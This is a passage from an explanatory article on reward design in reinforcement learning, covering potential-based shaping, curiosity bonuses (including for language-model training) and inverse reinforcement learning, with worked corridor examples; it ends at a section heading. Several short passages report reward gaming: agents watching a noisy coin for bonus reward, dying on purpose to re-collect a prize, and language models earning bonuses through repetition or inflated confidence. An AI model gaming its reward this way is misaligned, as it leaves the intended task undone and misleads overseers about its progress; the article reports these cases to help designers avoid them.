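If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, the first term vanishes. In a run that never ends, it shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

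In the corridor, let Φ be 0.5 times the cell number, with zero for the goal. A trip from cell 0 to cell 1 and back now earns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. On the direct walk, the bonuses for the first three steps are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. The bonus for the last step is 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, which cancels the earlier bonuses after discounting, so the agent is not penalized overall for reaching the goal. The total return is 0.729, the same as before shaping. Moving back and forth forever also still returns 0.

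The potential is like height on a hillside, where a walker who returns to the same spot has gained no height, whatever the route. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes this comparison precise by treating potential shaping as a kind of gradient, the mathematical counterpart of slope.

The bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it also preserves the gaps between policies. As Klassen points out in his slides, a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is therefore nearly optimal without it. This is useful in practice because training rarely finds an optimal policy.

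### Whether other bonuses can be safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus of another form may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer can assume something more about the task. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular task. In the corridor, with γ at 0.9, adding 0.2 for each step right leaves the direct walk as the best policy. But if the goal were worth 0.7 instead of 1, the same bonus would make shuttling better. A bonus built from a potential doesn't change which policy is best in either version, even if the environment responds to actions in a way the designer did not expect.

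Later work examines what is possible when the designer knows more. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises every change to a reward function that preserves the optimal policies of one particular task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) introduces ADOPS, a method that converts an existing bonus, such as one for curiosity, into a form that preserves the optimal policies. The total bonus under ADOPS can depend on what the agent does, which is impossible with a telescoping sum. The paper reports that ADOPS let agents learn in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very sparse rewards, where other methods that preserve optimality struggled.

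### Episodes that end in the wrong way

The proof depends on the potential being zero where an episode ends. Designers can easily break that condition, because a typical potential is non-zero in every state and training code often ends an episode when time runs out.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns nothing and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should prefer the second. Suppose the designer gives the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. From a state with potential zero, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, where γ is the discount factor. The agent will wrongly prefer the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as it nearly always is in practice.

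Grześ had earlier suggested giving no bonus on the final step. That doesn't work, because the sum then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which can mislead the agent in the same way. He later solved this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state the run stops. The same state keeps its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

Cut-offs need the same treatment. Suppose each episode in the corridor stops after at most five steps, and the designer leaves Φ at 1.5 for an agent in cell 3 at the cut-off. An agent that delays until the cut-off and ends in cell 3 then gets a return of 0.9⁵ × 1.5, or about 0.89, which is more than the 0.729 for reaching the goal. With γ at 0.99, delaying would return more than reaching the goal for cut-offs of up to 43 steps.

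In games with several learning agents, shaping should preserve the set of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no agent gains by changing only its own. Grześ describes proofs that potential-based shaping neither adds nor removes equilibria, but shows that a non-zero potential at the end of an episode can add one.

A potential may also change during training, for instance because the designer keeps improving an estimate. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012. The bonus becomes γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent enters the two states. The terms still cancel if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one credited when it entered. If a designer lowers the potential of cell 1 from 0.5 to 0.2 while the agent is there, and subtracts only 0.2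 when it leaves, the agent keeps a bonus of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 that should have cancelled.

### Shaping as a head start

Potential-based shaping has the same effect as adjusting the agent's initial estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents that use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. One starts with ordinary estimates and receives the shaping bonus. The other receives no bonus, but its estimates for each state start higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts.

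For example, suppose both agents step from cell 0 to cell 1 in the corridor, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. The shaped agent, whose estimates are all zero, receives a bonus of 0.45 and raises its estimate for that step by 0.225. The other agent receives nothing, but it already estimates cell 1 at 0.5, so its target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and it also raises its estimate by 0.225.

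The two agents also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, since the extra Φ(s) is the same for every action there. Nearly all common methods choose this way, including those that add some random exploration. Wiewiora therefore advises designers of small tasks to set the starting estimates and leave the reward unchanged. Shaping may still be useful where there are too many states for a table.

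Shaping gives an agent a head start, which has a clear benefit but also limits. Suppose an agent always picks the action with the highest estimate, tosses a coin when two are equal, and replaces an old estimate completely after each step. Without shaping, all its estimates stay at zero until it finds the goal, so its first episode takes 20 steps on average. With Φ at 0.5 times the cell number, it takes 8, because the agent needs only one step in the wrong direction to learn that the other direction is better.

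In the second episode, however, the same agent walks back and forth between cells 3 and 2 once or twice before it enters the goal. The potential of cell 3 is 1.5, but its correct value is 1, and the agent has to correct the difference through learning. The theorem rules out a permanent loop in the best policy but not a temporary one during learning.

A bad potential can do much more damage. Suppose a designer wrongly believes the middle of the corridor is dangerous, and sets Φ to −1 in cells 1, 2 and 3 and to 0 elsewhere. Walking to the goal is still the best policy. But if the agent steps into cell 1 and then back to cell 0, it estimates a step right at −0.9 and a step into the wall at 0, so it stays against the wall forever. Cells 2 and 3 have similar traps. The agent reaches the goal only if three coin tosses all come out in its favour, a chance of one in eight. Random exploration would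 eventually free it, but only after some wasted time.

Drawing on earlier research, Wiewiora reports that if the starting estimates are below the correct ones, the time needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high, and actions have predictable effects, the time grows far more slowly, only polynomially. An agent with high estimates gets less than it estimated from whatever it tries, so it moves on to something new, while an agent with low estimates sticks with the first thing that turns out better than estimated. When in doubt, a designer should therefore make the potential too high. Grześ reports that Asmuth and colleagues reached a similar rule for R-max, an algorithm that explores by treating unfamiliar actions as excellent. Their rule is that the potential should never be below the state's correct value.

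### Where a good potential comes from

The theorem holds for any potential, so it doesn't help in choosing one. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review not yet peer-reviewed, describes this choice as the practical problem that the theory leaves unsolved.

The ideal is known. If Φ(s) equals the correct value of each state under the best policy, learning becomes easy. The corridor's correct values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with zero for the goal, and they give these rewards once the goal's own reward of 1 is included:

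| Step | Φ = 0.5 × cell number | Φ = correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 (goal) | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 back to 0 | −0.50 | −0.154 |
| 2 back to 1 | −0.55 | −0.171 |
| 3 back to 2 | −0.60 | −0.190 |

In the last column, every correct step has a reward of zero and every mistake has an immediate negative reward, so the agent only needs to consider its next reward. A designer who knew these values would already know the best policy. In practice, the potential is a rough guess at them.

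Designers most often base the potential on distance. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, suggest minus the number of squares to the exit for a maze, and minus the distance to the object for a robot arm. Distance is easy to compute, but it ignores obstacles. In a maze, it will give a high potential to a dead end next to the exit, and the agent will spend time there before it learns to take another route.

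Ng and colleagues tested somewhat more careful estimates. Klassen describes a grid where the agent starts in one corner, the goal is in the opposite one, and every step gives a reward of −1. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so an attempted step towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress. The estimated value is therefore minus the distance divided by 0.8, which is −25 from 20 squares away. The researchers tried this estimate as the potential, and also tried a potential half its size.

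In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Plain distance to the goal would have misled it, so the potential was based on progress through the five stages. If t is the estimated number of steps for the task and n is the number of stages completed, the potential is −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is, on average, halfway through its current stage. The potential is −0.9t before the first flag and −0.3t after the third.

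Designers can also learn a potential from data. If people have shown how to do a task, states late in their demonstrations should have a higher potential than early ones. The 2026 review describes VIP, a robotics method that uses videos of people, without any record of their actions, to learn to estimate how close a scene is to a goal. Robots have used its estimates as dense rewards for tasks that were new to them. Another option is an agent's value function from an easier version of the task, which can keep improving during training if the designer handles the changes as Devlin and Kudenko prescribe.

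Language models can also supply guesses. In most research on this, the model writes a complete reward function. According to the review, such code may be sophisticated but come with no evidence except that it runs, whereas a simple potential can carry a much stronger guarantee. If the model instead rates how promising each state is, and the designer uses the ratings as potentials, a mistaken rating may slow learning but cannot change which policy is best.

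The same applies to the ratings that people used as rewards in the Hungry Thirsty study, such as 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. If that rating had been used as a potential, with γ at 0.99, the agent would have received 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003 per step for staying at the water. People were mostly right about which states are good, but they made the mistake of using their ratings directly as rewards.

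### How much faster agents learn

Ng and colleagues report that distance and subgoal potentials substantially reduced learning time. They tested on small grids where a good estimate of the value was easy to write down, so the results show what shaping can do under favourable conditions. Details matter more in harder tasks. The 2026 review cites work by Veviurko and colleagues, who found that changes to a reward that look reasonable in terms of the optimal policy can still greatly affect how well an agent learns from limited experience.

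In the best-known large-scale comparison, OpenAI's Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, learned about ten times faster with shaped rewards than from wins and losses alone. The comparison did not specifically test potentials. The developers, quoted by Mathewson, say they changed the signals and weights only a handful of times after the project began. They wanted to reward behaviour that they thought led to winning without building too many of their own expectations into the agent.

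A tenfold saving matters when training runs are expensive, which explains why designers accept shaping without a guarantee, as in most of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined. Such shaping requires more tuning and checking. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, warn that naively written rewards for a walking robot can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants and make the robot's performance erratic. Dota 2 has a clear winner, so OpenAI could check at any time whether agents trained on the hints were also winning games. A designer whose task has no such score would find it much harder to notice that an agent was collecting the added rewards without achieving the goal.

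## Curiosity: rewarding the agent for what it has yet to learn

A designer needs some idea of what progress looks like to write a useful shaping bonus. That is hard in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player searches a maze of rooms full of traps. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note that even a player who makes no mistakes goes hundreds of steps between rewards. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never earns one, so it has little to learn from.

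Researchers call this the exploration problem. One solution is to reward the agent for finding something new, whether or not it helps with the task. The reward at step t becomes

rₜ = eₜ + iₜ

where eₜ is the extrinsic reward, which comes from the task, and iₜ is the intrinsic reward. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the two names to psychology, which separates acting for an expected reward from acting out of enjoyment. While eₜ is still zero, the intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from, and the agent may come across the task's reward as it explores. The designer does not need to know where that reward is, but does need a formula for novelty.

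### Counting visits

The simplest formula counts how often the agent has visited each state s:

i = 1/√N(s).

The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Suppose an agent in cell 2 of the corridor has entered cell 1 24 times and cell 3 three times. A step left now earns 1/√25 = 0.2 and a step right earns 1/√4 = 0.5, so the bonus favours the less familiar side. The formula uses a square root because the typical error of an average of N measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent has the least evidence for its estimates.

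Counting stops working when states are camera images, because the same image hardly ever appears twice. Pseudo-counts solve this by treating a visit to one state as a partial visit to similar ones. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a pseudo-count that Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris devised in 2023. On each visit, the program flips a coin, records +1 or −1, and trains a neural network to predict the result from the state. The flips are random, so the network's best prediction is the average of the flips for that state. After one visit the average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After two visits the average is 0 half the time and +1 or −1 otherwise, so its square is 1/2 on average. After n visits the square is 1/n on average, so the network's squared output gives an estimate of how many times the state has been visited. A single coin gives a very noisy estimate, so Zhang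 and colleagues flip 20 at a time.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

Another way to measure novelty is to train a model that predicts what will happen next, and to reward the agent when the prediction is wrong. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use the reward

i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

Here φ(s′) is a list of numbers describing the next state, φ̂(s′) is the model's prediction of that list, and the double bars denote the distance between them. The factor η scales the bonus. The model makes few errors in parts of the environment that the agent has explored thoroughly, so the agent earns more by going elsewhere.

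But some things remain unpredictable however long the agent watches them. Schmidhuber's example is a television showing white noise, and a fair coin is a simpler one. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error, which is the agent's reward, is 0.25 on every toss. Suppose someone tosses this coin at every step in cell 0 of the corridor, and the agent has already learned to predict everything else. With γ at 0.9, staying to watch returns 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5 and walking to the goal returns 0.729, so the best policy is to watch the coin.

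Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. The agent can't control the leaves and they don't affect it, so errors in predicting them should not count. To exclude them, the researchers train a second network to infer from two successive states which action the agent took between them. The leaves don't help with this task, so the network tends to drop them from φ and keep things that the agent controls.

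This does not deal with noise that the agent causes. If pressing a button switches a television to a random channel, the change of picture reveals that the agent pressed the button. The picture is therefore useful to the network, but the channel is still unpredictable.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

Schmidhuber proposed a more thorough solution in 1991, which is to reward improvement in the predictions. Oudeyer and colleagues later developed similar ideas. Learning progress is

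i = (error before learning from an experience) − (error after it).

An agent that starts by predicting 0.9 for the coin has an average squared error of 0.41. As its prediction moves to 0.5, the error falls to 0.25 and the agent earns 0.16 in total. After that it earns nothing from the coin, so it has no reason to stay. The agent can earn more from a lamp that always lights when the agent presses a switch. If its first prediction is 0.5, the error falls from 0.25 to zero and the agent earns 0.25. Without discounting, progress rewards telescope as shaping bonuses do, so their total can never exceed the initial error.

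Information gain applies the same idea to beliefs. If p(h) is the probability that the agent assigns to a hypothesis h, the reward for an observation is

i = Σ p_after(h) log₂ [p_after(h)/p_before(h)],

which measures in bits how far the observation has moved the agent's beliefs. Suppose a lever either opens a door or does nothing, and the agent thinks both equally likely. The first pull settles the question and earns one bit, while further pulls earn nothing. Tossing a coin that the agent already knows to be fair also earns nothing, because the result doesn't change any belief.

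These rewards are hard to compute in practice. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and Burda and colleagues also found that such methods needed too much computation to run at scale. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes WorldLLM, a system that writes its hypotheses about an environment in ordinary language. Prediction error worked best as WorldLLM's reward, and learning progress did worse because it was difficult to estimate.

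Empowerment is a related intrinsic reward that measures how much influence the agent has over its future. In an environment with no randomness, it is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. An agent that can reach any of eight rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and one that cannot leave its room has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Unlike a curiosity reward, empowerment does not disappear as the agent learns.

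### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues avoided the difficulty of measuring progress by changing what the agent has to predict. Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each image x into a list of numbers. A predictor network f̂ learns to produce the same numbers from the images that the agent encounters. The bonus is the remaining error,

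i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The numbers are useful, though meaningless in themselves, because the predictor makes smaller errors on images like those it has trained on. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit was lower when the training set included more examples of that digit.

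Prediction errors have four causes, according to Burda and colleagues: too little data, randomness, a model that is too simple or lacks information, and training that fails to find the best model. A curiosity bonus should respond only to the first. RND removes the error due to randomness because the target network always gives the same output for the same image, and it removes the error due to an inadequate model if the two networks have the same design. A coin flip therefore stops producing much of a bonus once the predictor has been trained on both sides a few times. Static on a screen could produce a bonus for longer, since each frame is a new image and the predictor has to learn to match the target's outputs for static in general.

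### Doom, Mario and *Montezuma's Revenge*

Pathak and colleagues tested their curiosity reward in a nine-room maze from the shooting game *Doom*. The agent gets a reward of 1 for finding a vest, and an episode ends after 2,100 steps. The best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps. They report that the curiosity reward was crucial for finding the vest when the agent started far away. In *Super Mario Bros.*, they gave the agent only the curiosity reward. It still got through a significant part of the first level, and what it learned there helped it explore later levels faster.

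Burda and colleagues ran 128 copies of *Montezuma's Revenge* at once, for 1.97 billion frames in most experiments. The first level has 24 rooms. Without copying human players or reading the game's internal data, the best earlier methods had found about half of them. Agents trained on the RND bonus alone consistently found more than half, and one found 21. In the best setting, four runs out of five reached a score of 6,700 at some point. The scores then fell because picking up the same key again soon stopped earning a bonus. When Burda and colleagues added the game's own reward, their best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. As far as they knew, theirs was the first method to beat the average human score without human examples or the game's internal data.

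If curiosity rewards stop at "game over", an agent will avoid a risky jump into an unexplored room, because dying would end its chance of discovering anything later. Burda and colleagues therefore let the intrinsic return continue into the next game. They still ended the return from the game's own reward at "game over", because otherwise the agent might collect an early prize, die on purpose and restart to collect it again. They trained a separate value function for each return and added the two together.

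Curiosity works unusually well in video games because a player normally has to succeed to see anything new. A household robot, however, could find plenty of novelty through unwanted behavior, such as breaking plates.

RND is no longer the strongest method of its kind. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) presents an agent that learns a model of its world by predicting an older copy of its own internal representation, and uses the prediction error as the curiosity reward. The agent beat both RND and Pathak's method on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore. RND is still a common baseline, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compares shaping rewards written by a language model with it.

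### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Language models that learn to solve mathematics problems also face an exploration problem. As the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains, the model typically gets a reward only for its final answer, after a long chain of reasoning. If it almost never reaches the right answer, it learns very little, and even if it sometimes does, training may only make it repeat solutions it could already find. Since 2025, researchers have tested several ways of rewarding the model for trying something different.

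Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting. They turned each response into a list of numbers that summarises its meaning (an embedding) and sorted the lists into cells. Most responses landed in the same cell or its neighbours, so the counts did not distinguish between them. They then used the model's own surprise at what it had written. For a response of T tokens (words or parts of words), the bonus is

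B = −(1/T) Σ log π(token),

where π is the probability that the model gave to each token. If every token had a probability of 0.9, B is about 0.11. If every token had a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.69.

A model could earn this bonus by writing improbable nonsense, so Dai and colleagues limit it. If r is the reward for correctness, the model receives

r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

where ω is a weight, κ sets the limit and α scales the bonus. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn −1, ω is 1 and κ is 4. The bonus can then never exceed 0.25. A surprising right answer earns at most 1.25, and a surprising wrong answer still gets −0.75 or less. The heaviest penalty falls on wrong answers that the model gave with confidence.

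Dai and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on four sets of mathematics problems. The average was 48.2 with standard training and 50.6 with the bonus. With a different training algorithm, a bonus based on disagreement between 16 estimates of the value function raised the average from 46.5 to 48.6.

Zhang and colleagues returned to counting, using a second copy of the language model to run the coin-flip method. They argue that the problem is simpler in mathematics than in a game because the next state is just the text so far plus one token, so only the reward is uncertain. On six sets of mathematics problems, the bonus raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 42.2% with one training algorithm and from 42.2% to 44.9% with another.

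The bonus also needed filtering because it rewarded pointless repetition, unnecessary code and rare characters, which are the language model's version of the noisy television. The filters keep only the strongest signals in each response, discard isolated spikes, and remove the bonus from text unrelated to the problem.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty inside the network. As a language model processes a response, it produces lists of numbers called hidden states, and the researchers average these into one list h. The bonus compares the responses in a batch:

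b = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ.

The matrix Σ records which directions the batch already covers, and λ is a small constant. Suppose three of four responses have the same h, of length 1, and the fourth response's h is perpendicular to it. With λ close to zero, the first three each get a bonus of about 1/3, and the fourth gets about 1.

Training with the bonus helped the model find correct answers over many attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, a model trained with the bonus solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as a conventionally trained one did with 256. When Tuyls and colleagues used the same measure to pick varied responses from fixed models, stronger models gained more and some weak ones got worse. The measure also failed on text generated with much added randomness, probably because incoherent responses look novel too.

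Conventional training often reduces the variety of a model's answers, and a bonus does not always restore it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a kind of database query that their model had not trained on. Before training, the model solved 94.6% of the tasks within 16 attempts. Conventional training made its first attempts more accurate but cut this figure to 82.9%, and adding the bonus raised it only to 85.6%. These training experiments used models with four to eight billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems.

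Three papers from 2026 develop these ideas. *ExTra* measures the distance between embeddings instead of sorting them into cells. *Rubric Curriculum RL* applies the hidden-state bonus to tasks whose answers no program can check, and adds a usefulness bonus inspired by Schmidhuber's work on compression. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* uses a novelty signal to steer a model while it generates text, without further training.

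Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling such bonuses curiosity. In the older research, the agent learns to predict how the world responds to its actions, and chooses actions that will improve its predictions. A bonus for improbable text measures only how varied the model's output is. The objection doesn't fit the disagreement bonus so well, since that bonus uses estimates of the reward a response will get. It also matters less in mathematics, where there is no outside world to investigate, than for a model that runs experiments or explores unfamiliar software. For such models, Amayuelas and colleagues suggest testing whether the agent prefers the more informative of several actions with similar value for the task, and whether that preference disappears when someone switches off the intrinsic reward.

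### When the bonus changes the goal

A curiosity bonus is supposed to help the agent learn the task, but the agent maximises the sum of both rewards, so too large a bonus changes which policy is best. If the coin's bonus of 0.25 is multiplied by a weight β and γ is 0.9, staying in cell 0 to watch the coin forever returns 2.5β. When β is above about 0.29, this is more than the 0.729 the agent gets for reaching the goal. With γ at 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.04.

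Bonuses based on counts fade by themselves as the agent revisits the same states, though slowly. A visit still earns 0.01 after 10,000 visits. Designers can also reduce the weight on a schedule. Dai and colleagues compared several schedules for their surprise bonus:

| Weight of the bonus during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.7 |
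| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Stays high, then drops abruptly | 50.6 |

A bonus that never faded did not improve results on average. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it, so the model could finish training with rewards for correctness alone. The differences were one or two points on one small model, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere.

Fading the bonus requires guessing when the agent has explored enough. The alternative is to rewrite the bonus so that it never changes which policy is best. One way is to cancel the bonuses when the episode ends. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns bonuses of 0.5 on its first step and 0.3 on its second, in an episode of four steps. Their discounted sum is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.77. Subtracting 0.77/0.9³, or about 1.06, from the reward on the last step cancels this sum exactly. Every policy then has the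 same return as it would without the bonus, much as with a shaping bonus built from a potential.

The penalty needed to offset a bonus grows quickly with the length of the episode. A bonus of 1 on the first of 100 steps would require a penalty of about 34,000 on the last, which few learning algorithms could handle. More flexible conversions, such as ADOPS, the method that worked in *Montezuma's Revenge*, are therefore attractive in long games.

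### A reward that depends on what the agent knows

Most reward functions are behaviourist in Byrnes's sense, meaning that they depend only on what the agent visibly does and causes. Curiosity rewards are different because the program has to examine the agent's records or predictions to compute them. If two agents enter the same room in the same way, the one that has never been there before gets the larger reward. The experiments with games show that agents can learn complicated behaviour from this kind of reward.

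Prediction error is unusually easy to measure, because the program can compare a prediction with what happened next without interpreting any part of the network. Other internal states, such as an honest intention or concern for someone's welfare, would be harder to reward. To reward an honest intention, the program would have to find it among millions of numbers, and no later observation would plainly show whether it had found the right ones.

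Curiosity in games also has a safeguard that other internal rewards may lack. In RND, the predictor is separate from the policy and trains only to reduce its own errors. The agent can influence the bonus by going somewhere new, but it can't make the predictor worse. Dai and colleagues' bonus comes from the policy itself, so they had to limit it because the model can increase it just by writing differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes Intuitor, a method that rewards a model solely for its confidence in its own answers, which is almost the opposite of rewarding surprise. A model trained this way could raise its reward by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate. A designer can detect this on mathematics problems by checking the answers.

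## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring the reward from behaviour

Curiosity can help an agent find a reward, but the designer still has to supply the reward for the task itself, which is hard for a task like driving. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could both drive competently but could not confidently say how much weight a reward function should give to speed, following distance, pedestrians and the choice of lane. People who teach a teenager to drive demonstrate how to do it instead of listing such weights.

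Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrated behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour maximises. This reverses the ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward function is given and the behaviour has to be found. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

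Although copying a person's actions is simpler than inferring the reward behind them, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function still applies. If a road closes, for example, an agent that has copied a driver's turns on the way to work can no longer follow them, but one that has learned that the driver wants to arrive quickly can look for another route.

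### Many rewards fit the same walk

Suppose someone in the five-cell corridor always steps right, and a program has to work out why. Let r₂, r₃ and r₄ be the rewards for entering cells 2, 3 and 4. From cell 3, a step right returns r₄. The person could instead step left and then walk to the goal, which would return r₂ + 0.9r₃ + 0.81r₄. Stepping right is therefore optimal only if

r₄ ≥ r₂ + 0.9r₃ + 0.81r₄.

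A reward of 1 for the goal satisfies this inequality, since 1 is more than 0.81. A reward of −1 for every step also satisfies it, since −1 is more than −2.71, and so does a reward of zero everywhere, since both sides are then zero. All three reward functions also satisfy the similar inequalities for the other cells. The zero reward fits any behaviour, so an agent that inferred it would have learned nothing.

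Ng and Russell addressed this by choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for cells 2 and 3 gives the widest gap in the inequality above. That makes ordinary floor as bad as the goal is good, although the walk gives no evidence that the person minds the floor. The rule produces a single answer, but one that depends partly on the choice of rule and not only on the person's behaviour.

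### Matching an expert's results

Abbeel and Ng found that an agent can do as well as an expert without knowing the expert's reward function. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as, in a driving task, whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit something. The return is then a sum of each feature's discounted total, with the same weights. If the agent's totals match the expert's, their returns match too, whatever the weights.

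Their algorithm searches for matching totals. Suppose a driver spends about half her time in the left lane and half in the right, so that with γ at 0.9 her discounted totals are 5 and 5. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its totals. A parked car has totals of 0 and 0.
2. Find the weights under which the driver beats every policy so far by the widest margin. Here they are equal weights on the two lanes.
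3. Train an agent on those weights. Under equal weights either lane is as good as the other, so the agent may stay in the left lane, with totals of 10 and 0.
4. Repeat. The widest margin now comes from rewarding only the right lane, and the next agent stays there, with totals of 0 and 10.
5. Stop when no weights give the driver more than a tiny margin. That has now happened, because any weights that favour her over one lane-keeping agent favour the other agent over her.

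If a coin toss before each trip decides which of the two lane-keeping agents drives, the average totals are 5 and 5. These match the driver's totals exactly, but the car never changes lanes, whereas she often does. If she changed lanes to overtake slow lorries, and no feature measures being stuck behind a lorry, then the agent has not learned the purpose of her lane changes. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loss from an incomplete list of features is at most proportional to the part of the reward that the features leave out, but that part may be large.

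They also calculated how many demonstrations are enough. With 64 features and γ at 0.99, their formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence that the agent will come within a tenth of the maximum possible return. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a real task may need far fewer.

### Allowing for imperfect demonstrations

People take wrong turns and vary their routes for no clear reason, so there may be no useful reward function that makes everything they do optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the assumption of perfect choices with a probability for each path:

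P(path) = exp(θ·f)/Z.

Here f is the vector of the path's feature totals, θ is the vector of weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so paths with equal rewards are equally likely. Among all the distributions that reproduce the observed feature totals, this one has the greatest entropy, which means that it favours some paths over others only as much as is needed to match those totals.

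Suppose a commuter takes path A on 73% of mornings and path B on 27%, and the only difference is that A includes an extra kilometre of main road. With a weight of zero on main roads, the model predicts an even split and an average of 0.5 extra kilometres. The observed average is 0.73, so the algorithm raises the weight until the predicted average matches it. This happens at a weight of about 1, where the model gives path A a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73%.

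A city has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up at each junction the exponentiated rewards of every way to finish the trip. These sums give the probability of each turn. A forward pass then computes how often a driver would use each road, and the algorithm compares the feature totals with those of the real trips.

Ziebart and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, which they described with 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They learned each feature's weight in the reward from about 1,850 trips, then predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their starting points and destinations.

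| Method | Average share of the real route predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Weights that make real routes beat the alternatives by a margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Exponential choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Exponential choice between whole paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The last two methods differ when routes share a beginning. Suppose one turn leads to a single route and the other leads to two, and all three routes are equally good. The method that chooses at each junction gives the first route a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, while the method that chooses between whole paths gives each route a third. The improvement over predicting the fastest route was modest, and nearly half the predictions still missed more than a tenth of the trip.

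Adversarial methods, which appeared from 2016 onwards, replace the hand-written features with a neural network. A classifier learns to distinguish the person's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that look like the person's. The classifier and the agent train in turn. If the person takes path A 73% of the time and the agent takes each path half the time, a perfect classifier gives a reward of log(0.73/0.5), or 0.38, for path A and log(0.27/0.5), or −0.62, for path B, so the agent shifts towards A. When the agent also takes A 73% of the time, both rewards are zero and the classifier can no longer tell the agent's actions from the person's.

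By then the agent imitates the commuter well, but the final reward contains no preference that could be used elsewhere. A later variant, adversarial IRL, builds the agent's own action probabilities into the classifier. The learned part then settles at log 0.73 for A and log 0.27 for B, a difference of about 1, which is the same preference that the maximum-entropy method finds. Researchers have used adversarial imitation to model how taxi drivers decide where to look for their next passenger.

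### The same choices from opposite wants

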